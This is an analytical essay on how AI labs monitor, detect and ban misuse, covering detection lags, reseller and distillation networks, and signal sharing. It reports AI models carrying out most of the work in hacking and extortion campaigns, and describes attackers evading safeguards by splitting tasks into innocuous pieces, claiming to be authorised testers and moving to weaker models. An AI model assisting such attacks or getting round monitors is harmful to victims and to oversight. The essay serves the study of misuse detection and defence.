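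Benchmarks also contain a far higher share of misuse than real traffic, which inflates some popular scores. One is F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of harmful cases the monitor catches. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would have an F1 of 0.94 on a test in which half the cases were harmful. At the lab with 1,000 abusers among 10 million accounts, the same monitor's F1 would be 0.02. Pramod and colleagues therefore report recall at a fixed false positive rate. But their 10% limit would produce about a million false alarms at that lab, so it would suit only a first check followed by much stricter ones.

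The timing results are probably somewhat optimistic. Pramod and colleagues chose each monitor's threshold to give the best result on the same cases they used to test it. When they set the threshold on separate cases, the share of divided tasks that the Gemma monitors flagged in time fell by about 12 percentage points on average. A language model also wrote the agents' messages, and language models marked where the harm in the divided tasks began. In a check of 40 transcripts, two models chose exactly the same message 67.5% of the time.

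## Do AI labs catch misuse sooner than platforms did?

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic argues that it can often stop an influence operation "before it gets off the ground" because it sees the operation while people are still building it. If so, labs should detect operations much sooner than Facebook, which took 32 months to announce that it had found the Internet Research Agency.

Evidence of an operation can sit in a lab's data for months before anyone notices it. To test whether labs catch misuse sooner than platforms did, an outsider needs to know when the misuse began, when the lab noticed it and when it banned the accounts. Labs rarely publish all three dates.

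The table lists the cases from 2025 and 2026 with the most useful dates. They come from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and September 2026 report, and from OpenAI's February 2026 report and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). Where a lab gave no date for a ban, "by" marks the latest month in which it could have happened.

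| Case | Earliest dated sign | First detection | Ban | Source of the lead | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean hackers posing as recruiters | 22 October 2024 | Same day | Same day | Automated checks | Anthropic |
| Chinese hackers in Vietnam | Not dated; the campaign lasted nine months | Not dated | Not stated | Ad hoc threat hunting | Anthropic |
| Ransomware seller | January 2025 | Not dated | By August 2025 | Not given | Anthropic |
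| Data extortion | Not dated; 17 victims in a month | June 2025 | By August 2025 | Ad hoc threat hunting | Anthropic |
| Chinese espionage campaign | Not given | Mid-September 2025 | Over the next ten days | Sustained activity set off detection | Anthropic |
| Russian "Rybar" content farm | August 2025 | Not dated | By February 2026 | Not given | OpenAI |
| Campaign against Japan's prime minister | Mid-October 2025 | Not dated | Late October 2025 to February 2026 | Not given | OpenAI |
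| Comments defending an alleged cult leader in Argentina | 14 October 2025 | Not dated | By February 2026 | Not given | OpenAI |
| Network of 70 fake news sites (GTG-54002) | June 2025 | Possibly 11 September 2025 | December 2025 to August 2026 | Internal investigation | Anthropic |
| Reseller serving virologists | Not given | May 2026 | May 2026 | A classifier blocked a request | Anthropic |
| Stolen API key | Not dated; in use for about three weeks | Not dated | By August 2026 | Not given | Anthropic |
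| Malaysian election platform | 10 May 2026 | Not dated | By August 2026 | Internal detection | Anthropic |
| Russian drone-swarm software | Mid-May 2026 | Not dated | By August 2026 | Internal investigation | Anthropic |
| Fake think tank run from Russia | February 2025 | Not dated | By August 2026 | Investigation of AI-generated posts | OpenAI |

Only the North Korean case has a date in every column, and it is the fastest. It shows that a lab can act very quickly when it already has identifying details about an offender. The hackers opened four accounts from IP addresses and domains that Google and the security company Silent Push had already connected to North Korea. Anthropic's automated checks banned two of the accounts immediately, and the hackers abandoned the other two without sending any prompts.

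At the other extreme, the Chinese hackers used Claude during a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese telecommunications companies, government databases and agricultural systems. OpenAI may have taken even longer to find and ban the Russian operators who were using ChatGPT to promote the "International Burke Institute", a fake think tank that claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. The website was registered 18 months before OpenAI published the case, but OpenAI did not say when the operators started using ChatGPT, so the lag could be anywhere from a few weeks to 18 months.

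Most of these lags are probably shorter than the platforms' lags for influence operations before 2020, but they are not clearly shorter than the roughly four months Facebook took to remove Doppelganger in 2022. Part of the improvement is also due to ChatGPT's release only in November 2022, which means no ChatGPT case could yet have a lag as long as Secondary Infektion's five years.

### Still being built, or already running?

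All nine influence operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report had published some material, so Anthropic did not stop any of them entirely at the planning stage. Most had reached few real people. On the Breakout Scale, Anthropic placed one operation in category 1, three in category 2, three in category 3 and one in category 4. It did not rate the ninth, in which four accounts wrote text for Russian state media that appeared on established outlets such as Sputnik. But a small audience is weak evidence that Anthropic caught an operation early, as it was with Facebook's takedowns.

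The French advertising agency's network, which Anthropic calls GTG-54002, shows that an operation can already be large soon after it starts. The agency registered its fake news sites within ten weeks in mid-2025. Its 70 matching X accounts promoted the articles, and more than 250 fake commenters, most created in June and July 2025, amplified them. The network rewrote the same stories with opposite political slants for different audiences, apparently depending on who was paying.

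Anthropic states that it detected signs of coordination on 11 September 2025, when the sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes. That could be the day Anthropic noticed the coordination, or only the date of articles that investigators found later. If Anthropic noticed that day, it took at least 11 weeks to disrupt the network, because the report covers operations disrupted from December 2025 onward. Otherwise, the time it took to detect the coordination is unknown. Either way, the network seems to have operated for at least four months, and perhaps more than a year. Anthropic describes this as an early disruption because the network had not yet built a real audience.

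The date of a ban matters more when a campaign has a deadline. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to write Russian-language articles about Moldovan politics, and amplified fabricated claims about the country's president before the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025. Anthropic banned the editor in December at the earliest. If the editor was already using Claude before the vote, the ban came at least two months too late to protect it.

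Some cases fit Anthropic's claim better. Anthropic banned the developer of the Persian Gulf surveillance platform at the pilot stage. OpenAI reported a similar case in June 2025 involving ScopeCreep, malware whose developer used ChatGPT. According to a passage that CISO2CISO reproduces, OpenAI caught the developer in what looked like the early stages, and industry partners took down the site that hosted the code.

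A lab's early view of misuse may help most with weapons work. Governments and United Nations panels have traditionally discovered weapons programmes by examining recovered hardware and public sources. Anthropic instead found a group in northern Yemen while the group was using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon, but the group had already test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and the engineers returned to Claude within hours to find out why. They had also built simulation tools that would work without Claude, so they could continue after the ban.

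Several systems in the other surveillance cases were already in use. An Iranian unit had released a Firefox extension that harvested people's identities from social networks. Another unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year. Claude wrote daily briefings on dissidents for a Chinese security bureau across many sessions without intervention.

The campaign against Japan's prime minister shows that a lab can see an operation before the platforms do and still act after them. OpenAI evidently did not ban the user as soon as ChatGPT refused to help, since the same user returned about two weeks later and asked it to edit a progress report. According to the user, social media platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within the first few days.

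### Who supplied the leads

Anthropic gives a source for the lead in each of its nine influence operations:

| Source of the lead | Operations |
|---|---|
| Internal investigations | The French news network, Iranian state institutions, the Bangladeshi fake news, the exiled Iranian opposition movement, the United Arab Emirates |
| Internal detections | The Malaysian election platform, Russian state media |
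| Outside tips | The Central African Republic, Kenya |

Seven of the nine cases therefore began inside the company, whereas Facebook found at least 10 of its 17 networks in December 2020 with outside help. This is some evidence that reading an operation's prompts makes up for the lack of complaints from victims. But there are few cases, and an investigation described as "internal" may still have started with outside information. Anthropic investigated the Kenyan case internally, but only after a tip from OpenAI. An investigation into a whole region could likewise have started with a newspaper article.

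The operation in the Central African Republic also had the highest Breakout rating of the eight operations Anthropic rated. A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital, used Claude to produce daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station. The research project All Eyes on Wagner had reported that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded the station in 2017. The operator traded airtime for places in a Russian state media training programme, so that official Russian material would reach listeners as ordinary national programming.

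Much of the evidence was in the prompts. The operator told Claude to include pro-Russian and anti-French talking points and to avoid formatting that looked machine-written. Claude also drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and the operator produced forged letters from the gendarmerie and the defence ministry. But Anthropic learned of the network from the researchers, who also confirmed the identities of those involved.

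Most of the output looked like the work of a local journalist, which may explain why Anthropic's own systems did not find it first. An instruction to favour one country over another is common in lawful political writing, but it becomes much stronger evidence of misuse once someone has connected the account to a Wagner-funded radio station. Anthropic then built automated detections from what it had learned, so the tip may help it find the next such operation on its own.

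Other investigations also began with outside information. OpenAI started investigating a Russian account that wrote articles for African news sites after a lead from Meta. Anthropic found many accounts belonging to North Korean IT workers, who used false identities to get remote jobs at foreign companies, through public reporting, and then found more with help from private intelligence partners. About 80% of the workers' Claude use was consistent with already having a job, so Anthropic did not catch most of this fraud at the application stage.

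Anthropic's automated monitors missed the hacking campaigns run by the extortionist and by the hackers in Vietnam. The company found both only through what it calls ad hoc threat hunting, in which investigators look for abuse without waiting for an automated alert. It then built new detection tools for both kinds of activity.

### When a day is too long

In the extortion case, one criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into networks, steal data and decide how much to demand. The attacks potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. Claude wrote ransom notes demanding between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, with deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. The criminal had claimed to be an authorised security tester in a file of standing instructions for Claude.

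Seventeen victims in a month is about one every two days. If Anthropic had banned the criminal a day after the first attack, the ban would probably have come too late for that victim, but about 16 others might have escaped. A detection lag that is too long to stop a single break-in can still be short enough to prevent most of a campaign, provided the offender doesn't open another account.

The trade-off is easy to calculate if harm accumulates evenly. If an attack lasts for a time T and the ban comes after a lag L, then:

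Share of harm prevented = 1 − L/T (or zero, if L is longer than T)

If harm builds up evenly over time, stopping a four-week spam campaign after one day prevents 96% of the harm (1 − 1/28). A one-day lag is too long to prevent any of the harm from a three-hour break-in, and the lab would have to act within 18 minutes to prevent 90% of it. Real break-ins leave a little more time because data theft usually comes near the end, so a flag after an hour could still prevent most of the harm.

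Attackers can realistically take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In Anthropic's September 2026 report, hackers with suspected ties to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding ransom, did so starting from one stolen developer token. In another attack, they took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Another criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days.

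Some of the suspected ShinyHunters hackers also stole API keys from their victims. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A platform that removed a network of fake accounts within three weeks would have done very well by 2017 standards. But three weeks was ample time for hackers who needed three hours to take over a company to find and attack new victims. The French-speaking hacker who attacked European political organisations had a month, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets.

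Malware can also leave a lab's control before an investigator can read a summary of the account's activity. Anthropic used Clio to find a Russian-speaking developer who was writing malware with Claude. Samples appeared on VirusTotal, a site where people check suspicious files, within two hours of Claude generating the code.

The most autonomous case was the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group built software that divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed to work for cybersecurity companies testing their clients' defences. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

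The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a weakness, writing an attack and getting inside, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Extracting and sorting a database took Claude another two to six hours. Claude sometimes invented credentials or presented public information as a discovery, and having to check its results slowed the operators down.

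The sustained activity finally triggered detection. At its peak, the software sent thousands of requests, several per second, which no person could do by hand. Such activity is a strong signal, but lawful automated software can produce it too, and it appears only after an attack is well under way. Anthropic did not say when the campaign began, so the detection lag is unknown, but some of the break-ins succeeded before detection.

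The response took another ten days, during which Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified victims and worked with the authorities. There may have been good reasons not to do everything at once, since a sudden ban on the first suspicious account could have warned the group before investigators found the others. But the group could still use any account not yet found to complete a database theft in an afternoon.

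Investigators can't work at that speed, so a lab has to rely on blocking requests as they arrive. In the virology case, Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked every exchange connected with the request for help on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. An investigation later exposed the reseller behind the request. The lag mattered less because the lab had withheld the dangerous help from the start. But blocking only works when a single request reveals enough to justify it, and the espionage group had designed its requests to reveal less than that.

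### The attackers who get further in

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) suggests that labs may have less time to react than they used to. It examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The company compared their activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' techniques, and gave each account a risk score. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

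Preparation was still the most common use, and about two-thirds of the accounts used AI for tasks such as writing malware. Only 54 of the 832 used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one computer to others inside a network. But over the year, help with phishing became less common and help with finding valid accounts inside a network became more common. Someone who asks which of a company's accounts have administrator rights has probably already broken in, while someone who asks for a phishing email has not, so the lab has lost most of its head start by the time it sees the later request.

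The rise from 33% to 56% may reflect changes in detection as well as in hackers. The 832 accounts are a subset of those Anthropic banned, chosen because there was enough information to assess them. Better detection could have raised the figure by catching more serious offenders in the second half of the year. Slower detection could also have raised it, since an account that stays open longer has more time to reach the later stages of an attack and leaves more evidence for an analyst to score. An outsider can't separate these explanations without knowing how old each account was when Anthropic banned it.

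The study also found that some obvious ways to prioritize accounts for investigation work poorly. The least skilled hackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, presumably because Claude could supply techniques the novices lacked. The espionage group had the maximum risk score of 100 but used 30 techniques, about as many as a lot of medium-risk accounts. It also made little difference whether someone used the chat window, the API or Claude Code. Anthropic found that the best sign of high risk was software that let the model carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human help. A lab that investigated such accounts first might have reached the espionage group sooner.

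### The cases nobody publishes

Labs may look slower to catch misuse than they usually are, because Anthropic publishes notable cases rather than typical ones. An account that a classifier stops after its third message rarely makes an interesting case study, whereas a network of fake news sites needs time to produce thousands of articles. The published cases therefore probably overrepresent long-running operations.

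Missed operations bias the evidence in the other direction, as they did for the platforms. Labs also have a commercial reason to describe their successes, and outsiders can't check how many failures they left out. Since no one knows how large these biases are, an average of the lags in the table would mean very little.

Missing dates also make this question harder to answer. OpenAI's June 2026 report describes two Chinese campaigns, one about the electricity that American data centres use and one about US tariffs. It doesn't state when either group started using ChatGPT, when OpenAI noticed, when it banned the accounts or where the lead came from. The closest clue to a start date is that some related X accounts were created in late 2025. X appears to have suspended some of those accounts independently of OpenAI's assessment, so the platform may have acted first in this case too.

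Even a complete set of dates from one lab might not cover the whole operation. The person behind the Godsin articles used ChatGPT to write prompts for Gemini, Google's model. If someone plans a campaign with one company's model in January and moves to another's in June, the second lab can report a one-week lag for an operation that is five months old.

A fairer comparison would follow the same operation through both a lab and a platform and compare when each first noticed it. For every organised campaign they ban, labs could make this possible by publishing the dates of the first request that broke the rules, the first flag and the ban, without naming anyone. But if a lab deletes API traffic after 30 days, the date of the first request may be lost before an investigator looks for it.

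## What do abusers do after they are banned?

Many get another account. In 2012 a fake Twitter account cost about four cents, and sellers usually delivered within a day. In *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013) studied this market by buying accounts. They then helped Twitter disable most of the accounts the sellers had in stock and measured how quickly the supply recovered.

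### Buying from 27 sellers

With Twitter's permission, the researchers bought 121,027 accounts from 27 sellers over ten months. The accounts cost more than $5,000 in total, according to Krebs on Security (2013). Ten of the sellers had their own websites, and the rest advertised on hacking forums or freelance job sites. Prices hardly changed during the study. Some sellers promised 48 hours of customer support, and one tried to sell the researchers the same 1,000 accounts three times.

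The sellers had plenty of IP addresses. To estimate how many, the researchers took a batch of accounts that one seller had registered within 24 hours, split it in half by time, and counted the addresses that appeared in both halves. As with two lists of abusive accounts, a small overlap implies a large total:

Estimated pool = (m + 1)(c + 1) / (r + 1) − 1

Here m and c are the numbers of addresses in the two halves, and r is the number in both. If each half contained 500 addresses and 11 appeared in both, the seller would have about 20,900 in total. The seller with the most addresses had roughly 22,000 on a single day, so blocking a few hundred would have made little difference.

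Twitter usually suspended fake accounts only after someone had used them for spam. It eventually suspended just 8% of the accounts the researchers bought and left unused. Sellers could therefore stockpile accounts. The median account was 31 days old when the researchers bought it, and one seller's accounts had a median age of 323 days. Buyers liked older accounts because Twitter required stronger evidence to suspend them.

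The researchers' detector used registration data instead. Sellers created accounts with software that left recognizable patterns. One program, for example, built each username from the account's first name plus a few random characters. The detector grouped accounts that had the same naming pattern and email provider. It then checked how they had signed up, including which steps the software had skipped and how fast it had completed the form, which took one seller's software no more than a second.

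The detector flagged several million accounts in a year of registrations. It detected 95% of the accounts the researchers had bought, and its precision was an estimated 99.99%, based on a hand-checked sample.

### Two weeks after the purge

Twitter suspended the accounts in batches of 10,000 and then 100,000, and watched for appeals before suspending the rest. Twitter received appeals for only 0.08% of the accounts, and judged that fraudsters had sent 93% of those appeals.

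The researchers immediately ordered more accounts from the ten sellers they thought had the largest stocks. Of the 14,067 that arrived, Twitter had already suspended 90%. One seller complained that every seller had lost its stock, and another temporarily stopped selling Twitter accounts. Two weeks later the researchers bought 6,879 more, of which 54% were suspended on arrival.

The share of working accounts had therefore risen from 10% to 46% in a fortnight. Sellers did not noticeably raise their prices, but a buyer who paid $40 per thousand and got no replacements would have paid much more for each working account:

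Just after the purge: $40 / 0.10 = $400 per thousand working accounts

Two weeks later: $40 / 0.46 ≈ $87 per thousand working accounts

The purge made accounts about ten times as expensive at first, but two weeks later they were only about twice as expensive as before. The researchers designed their detector for past registrations, which sellers could no longer change, and did not expect it to stay accurate once sellers adapted.

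Thomas and colleagues concluded that Twitter needed to catch fake accounts at registration and make registration more expensive. Even weak barriers helped. Accounts with a confirmed email address cost $47 per thousand, and those without one cost $30. When Twitter required a CAPTCHA, 92% of account sellers' attempts failed, but they kept trying until they had enough accounts.

Phone verification seemed to raise the price of accounts far more. The researchers report that phone-verified accounts on other services cost up to 150 times as much as unverified Twitter accounts, but they appear to be comparing the most expensive Facebook accounts, at $1.50, with the cheapest Twitter accounts, at $0.01. On Facebook alone, sellers advertised phone-verified accounts for $0.45 to $1.50, which is 4.5 to 15 times the $0.10 advertised for unverified ones. The researchers could not buy Facebook accounts to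 check the advertisements, so some may have been scams.

### The market in model access

People whom an AI lab has banned, or who live in a country it doesn't serve, can buy access from a reseller network. Anthropic reports that these networks, also known as transfer stations, open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic called one such network a "hydra cluster", after the mythical monster that grew new heads.

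The Twitter sellers' work ended when they handed over a password, but a model reseller handles every request, so it can replace a banned account without its customers noticing. It can also keep copies of their conversations. According to Anthropic, some resellers sell these copies to AI companies as training data, and the Chinese company SenseTime used transcripts from such sellers.

Resellers also use stolen API keys, which require no registration. One hacker with suspected ties to ShinyHunters downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and used software to scan them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. A more expensive sign-up process would not stop this kind of theft and could make stolen keys more attractive.

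Several organisations may use the same network. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In the Twitter market, one seller's accounts matched the patterns of nine other sellers, apparently because sellers shared software or resold one another's accounts. Such sharing makes a network easier to detect, since a pattern learned from one customer or seller may reveal others, but it makes it harder to work out who is responsible for a particular request.

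### The 2026 distillation campaigns

The largest known users of these networks are AI companies, which used them for distillation, or training one model on another model's answers. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic calls distillation illicit when a company does it covertly, on an industrial scale and without permission.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through over 24,000 fake accounts, as Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, recount. In September it reported further campaigns by those three companies and by Alibaba, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), Xiaomi and SenseTime. It gave totals for five of the seven:

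| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges Anthropic attributes to it | Fake accounts Anthropic mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 during one ten-day period |
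| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

The Alibaba campaign is the closest equivalent to the Twitter purge. When Anthropic banned the first pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second. Anthropic has not said how long this took or how much traffic was lost, so we can't tell whether the ban hurt Alibaba more or less than Twitter's purge hurt the account sellers.

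An earlier count suggests the campaign may even have grown. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in a letter, counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. If that count was complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came after 5 June, and the daily average rose from about 640,000 to about 2.2 million. Alternatively, Anthropic may have missed some traffic in June and traced it to Alibaba later.

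Anthropic made all these attributions, and most of the evidence is in its own logs. In a joint advisory on 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made similar accusations against six companies, five on Anthropic's list plus StepFun. This lends some support to Anthropic's account, though the agencies may have relied partly on information from the labs.

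None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Alibaba also had not responded to the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, in June. Associated Press (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the American claims groundless and said that AI companies around the world use distillation. Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, told Chen and Zhang that the accusations were meant to hold back Chinese AI. He also called distillation a widely adopted technique, which is true but doesn't address the alleged use of fake accounts.

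Anthropic also accused DeepSeek, like Moonshot, of secretly sending its customers' requests to Claude. China's internet regulator is now investigating both companies over this, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. Stan (2026) reports in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* that the regulator summoned all seven companies, and that neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot had commented publicly by 22 September. The regulator had not decided on any penalty, so the investigation doesn't confirm the allegation.

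### How much would a costlier account help?

At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account. At that rate, the cost of opening accounts hardly matters unless the lab also bans them quickly:

Account cost per exchange = cost of opening the account / (exchanges per day × days before the ban)

| Cost of opening an account | Banned after a week | Banned after an hour |
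|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.17 cents per exchange | 28 cents per exchange |
| $100 | 1.7 cents per exchange | $2.80 per exchange |

A higher price for accounts might deter a spammer but not a distiller. In a made-up example, a spammer who earns a few cents from each account might give up if an account cost a dollar, while an AI company that wants training data might pay $100 for one that lasted a week.

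Adapting to a ban may also be getting easier. The American advisory describes operators whose requests switched automatically to another route when a lab blocked the first. Anthropic reports a related case, in which hackers who appeared to belong to the Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard used AI agents to check whether security products recognised their malware and to rebuild it until none did. Facebook's engineers had tried to lengthen one phase of the adversarial cycle by forcing attackers to redo laborious work, but such work takes attackers less effort if an AI agent can do it.

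### Banning the network

Anthropic tries to identify the organisation behind reseller accounts and act against all of its accounts at once. If it banned them one at a time, the operator could work out which behaviour led to each ban while the other accounts kept running. A single large ban also leaves the operator with fewer accounts in reserve.

A mistake can then affect many people at once, because an honest company that provides an AI service to other businesses may also send thousands of customers' requests through shared addresses. Suspending a small batch first, as Twitter did, would limit the damage but also alert a real reseller.

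Stolen keys need a different response, because the account belongs to a victim. The lab can cancel the key and contact the owner without closing the account, but the owner's software will stop working until someone installs a new key.

### Asking for identification

Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. This is less intrusive than checking everyone, but it still affects innocent people. The monitor at the imaginary lab with 10 million accounts and 1,000 abusers wrongly flagged 99,990 accounts. If the lab asked those users for identification and 5% had no suitable document or refused to send one, about 5,000 innocent people would lose access, five times the number of abusers. A journalist who uses a VPN to avoid surveillance might have a good reason to refuse.

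Sellers can also pay to get past verification. The Facebook account sellers of 2012 used SIM cards from Estonia and Ukraine to pass phone verification. Identity checks are harder to pass, but a reseller could pay people to lend their names. According to Anthropic, MiniMax ran its own reseller network through a shell company with no obvious links to it. A check might confirm that such a company was legally registered without revealing who controlled it.

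### Giving new or unknown users less

Labs can also make a replacement account less useful. Anthropic does not offer its Mythos models to the general public, and in September it reported no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. With the release of Fable 5.1, it also limited how new API accounts can change earlier parts of some conversations, so an abuser who loses an old account can't fully replace it with a new one.

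Such limits make older accounts more valuable, however, which is why the Twitter sellers kept accounts for months. A lab could make stockpiling harder by requiring a verified identity or a record of normal, paid use for fuller access. But an independent researcher or a new company with no such record would have to wait longer for features that an established business already has.

A lab can also give suspected abusers worse answers without telling them. The American advisory recommends subtly altering the output that suspected distillers receive. Someone who collects millions of answers can't check them all, so the changes may be hard to notice. The Next Web points out that a wrongly suspected customer would also get worse answers and have no way to know. An innocent customer who is banned at least knows there is something to appeal, so secretly giving worse answers probably requires stronger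 evidence than a ban does.

Anthropic has also made Claude's transcripts less useful for distillers to train on. Claude now summarises its internal reasoning instead of showing it in full. Anthropic does not have to identify distillers to do this, but honest developers who want to see how Claude reached a wrong answer also get less information.

### Moving to another model

An abuser who can't get what they want from one model can try another, as the developer of the virologists' platform did. According to Anthropic, Zhipu first tried to distil hacking skills from Fable but gave up because Fable's safeguards made the results worse. Its employees then switched to Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American lab's leading model because they judged their safeguards to be weaker. A lab that protects only its newest model should expect some abusers to go back to an older one.

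Other operations use several models from the start. In the dating-app fraud, Claude played the invented people, a small model from another provider suggested replies for the gig workers, and a third model produced profile pictures. If one provider had banned the operators, they would have needed to replace only one part of the system. OpenAI warned in February 2026 that abusers may use different AI models at different stages of their work, citing the Chinese influence operator who had targeted Japan's prime minister.

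How much a ban achieves depends on how much worse the abuser's next best model is. A spammer loses little by switching to an open-weight model, since many of them can write a convincing advertisement. A hacker who depends on a model to run a long attack with little supervision may lose more. Zhipu's switch shows that safeguards can influence which model an abuser chooses, but Anthropic didn't compare the results, so we don't know how much Zhipu lost by switching.

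Open-weight models are the hardest to deal with because nobody can ban a person from a model on their own computer. The surveillance platform in Mali, for instance, ran on local models.

Distillation could make these alternatives more capable. Anthropic's research found that a model distilled from a frontier model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking, even when the answers used to train it contain little about those subjects. The original model's safeguards do not carry over. If a developer distills Claude and releases the new model's weights, anyone banned from Claude could use some of its abilities without an account. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, since distillation also helps its competitors, but that doesn't reduce the risk.

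Labs have trouble measuring how often abusers move to another lab's model. Anthropic probably learned about Zhipu's switch because Zhipu was still using Opus 4.6 to grade the other model's answers. If Zhipu had stopped using Claude entirely, Anthropic could not have told from its logs alone whether Zhipu had switched models or given up.

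## When should a lab tell police or other companies?

Someone banned by one lab can move to another lab's model, and the second lab could look for them if the first had warned it. Social media companies faced the same problem and built several systems to warn one another about content and users. They also report some users to the authorities, which can have far worse consequences for the user than losing an account.

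### How platforms share signals

Companies first shared information to help each other recognise images of child sexual abuse. Possessing these images is a crime, so companies can't share the images themselves, but they can share a hash, a short code that software calculates from a file. An ordinary hash changes completely if someone resizes the picture. In 2009, Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid solved this problem with PhotoDNA, which shrinks each picture to a standard size, removes the colour, divides the picture into squares and records how the brightness varies within each one. A resized copy has nearly the same code as the original.

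American companies that learn of apparent child abuse material on their services must report it to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit. The law doesn't require them to look for it. According to OpenAI, a report can include the material itself and information about the user and the child. NCMEC reviews the report and sends it to police.

Later systems extended the idea to other harms:

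| System | What members share | Who can see it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCMEC's hash lists | Hashes of known abuse images | Participating companies | New images have no hash yet |
| ThreatExchange (Facebook, 2015) | Harmful web domains, IP addresses, malware samples and other indicators | The members that each contributor chooses | One company's mistake can spread to others |
| The hash database of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), announced in 2016 | Hashes of terrorist images, videos and documents | Member companies | Outsiders can't inspect it, and its scope has grown |
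| Lantern (the Tech Coalition, 2023) | Usernames, email addresses, links, hashes and keywords connected with child exploitation | Participating companies | It can spread suspicion about a person |

Companies can usually agree on what child abuse material is, but terrorist material is harder to define. GIFCT's database at first covered groups on a United Nations sanctions list. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, GIFCT also began adding footage of such attacks, and in 2021 it expanded the database to include attackers' manifestos. Each addition had an obvious reason, but together they have made the database far broader. A hash match also doesn't show whether a video was posted by a supporter of the attack or by a journalist or human rights group sharing it as evidence. GIFCT lets each member decide how to respond to a match. Critics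 object that outsiders can't check the entries, though publishing the material for them to check would spread it.

A company's mistake about one person can be serious even if the company doesn't share it with other companies. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen groin for a doctor, and Google's software flagged the pictures as abuse. The New York Times reported the following year that police had cleared him but Google still refused to restore his account. If someone had added the pictures to a hash list shared between companies, others might have closed his accounts too.

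Lantern carries more of this risk because its signals can identify people. Companies are supposed to investigate a signal under their own rules before they act. In the pilot, links from the file-hosting company Mega helped Meta find and remove more than 10,000 accounts, Pages and profiles. An innocent person flagged by a signal could lose several accounts without learning that one company's suspicion led to all the bans.

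### What the labs pass on

AI labs now use the child-safety system too. OpenAI reported 126,226 pieces of content to NCMEC between January and June 2026, and Anthropic reported 5,005 between July and December 2025. The gap is weak evidence of which service has more abuse, because the companies differ in their products and number of users, and OpenAI can send several reports about one user or one image.

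Hash lists can't recognise an image that a model has just made, so labs also need classifiers. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) describes one that OpenAI released in November, which also estimates whether an image is AI-generated. In OpenAI's test on user-uploaded images, the classifier found about as many abusive images as the company's existing tool but flagged 48% fewer images overall, so reviewers would have roughly half as many to check. Vetted organisations can use it for free. OpenAI has also begun to take part in Lantern.

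Companies share information about other kinds of misuse less regularly. Labs and platforms have exchanged tips about influence operations, as in the earlier case where a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenya operation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. OpenAI (2025) lists the forum and the Tech Coalition, the group behind Lantern, among its partners. The exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often a warning from one lab leads to a ban at another.

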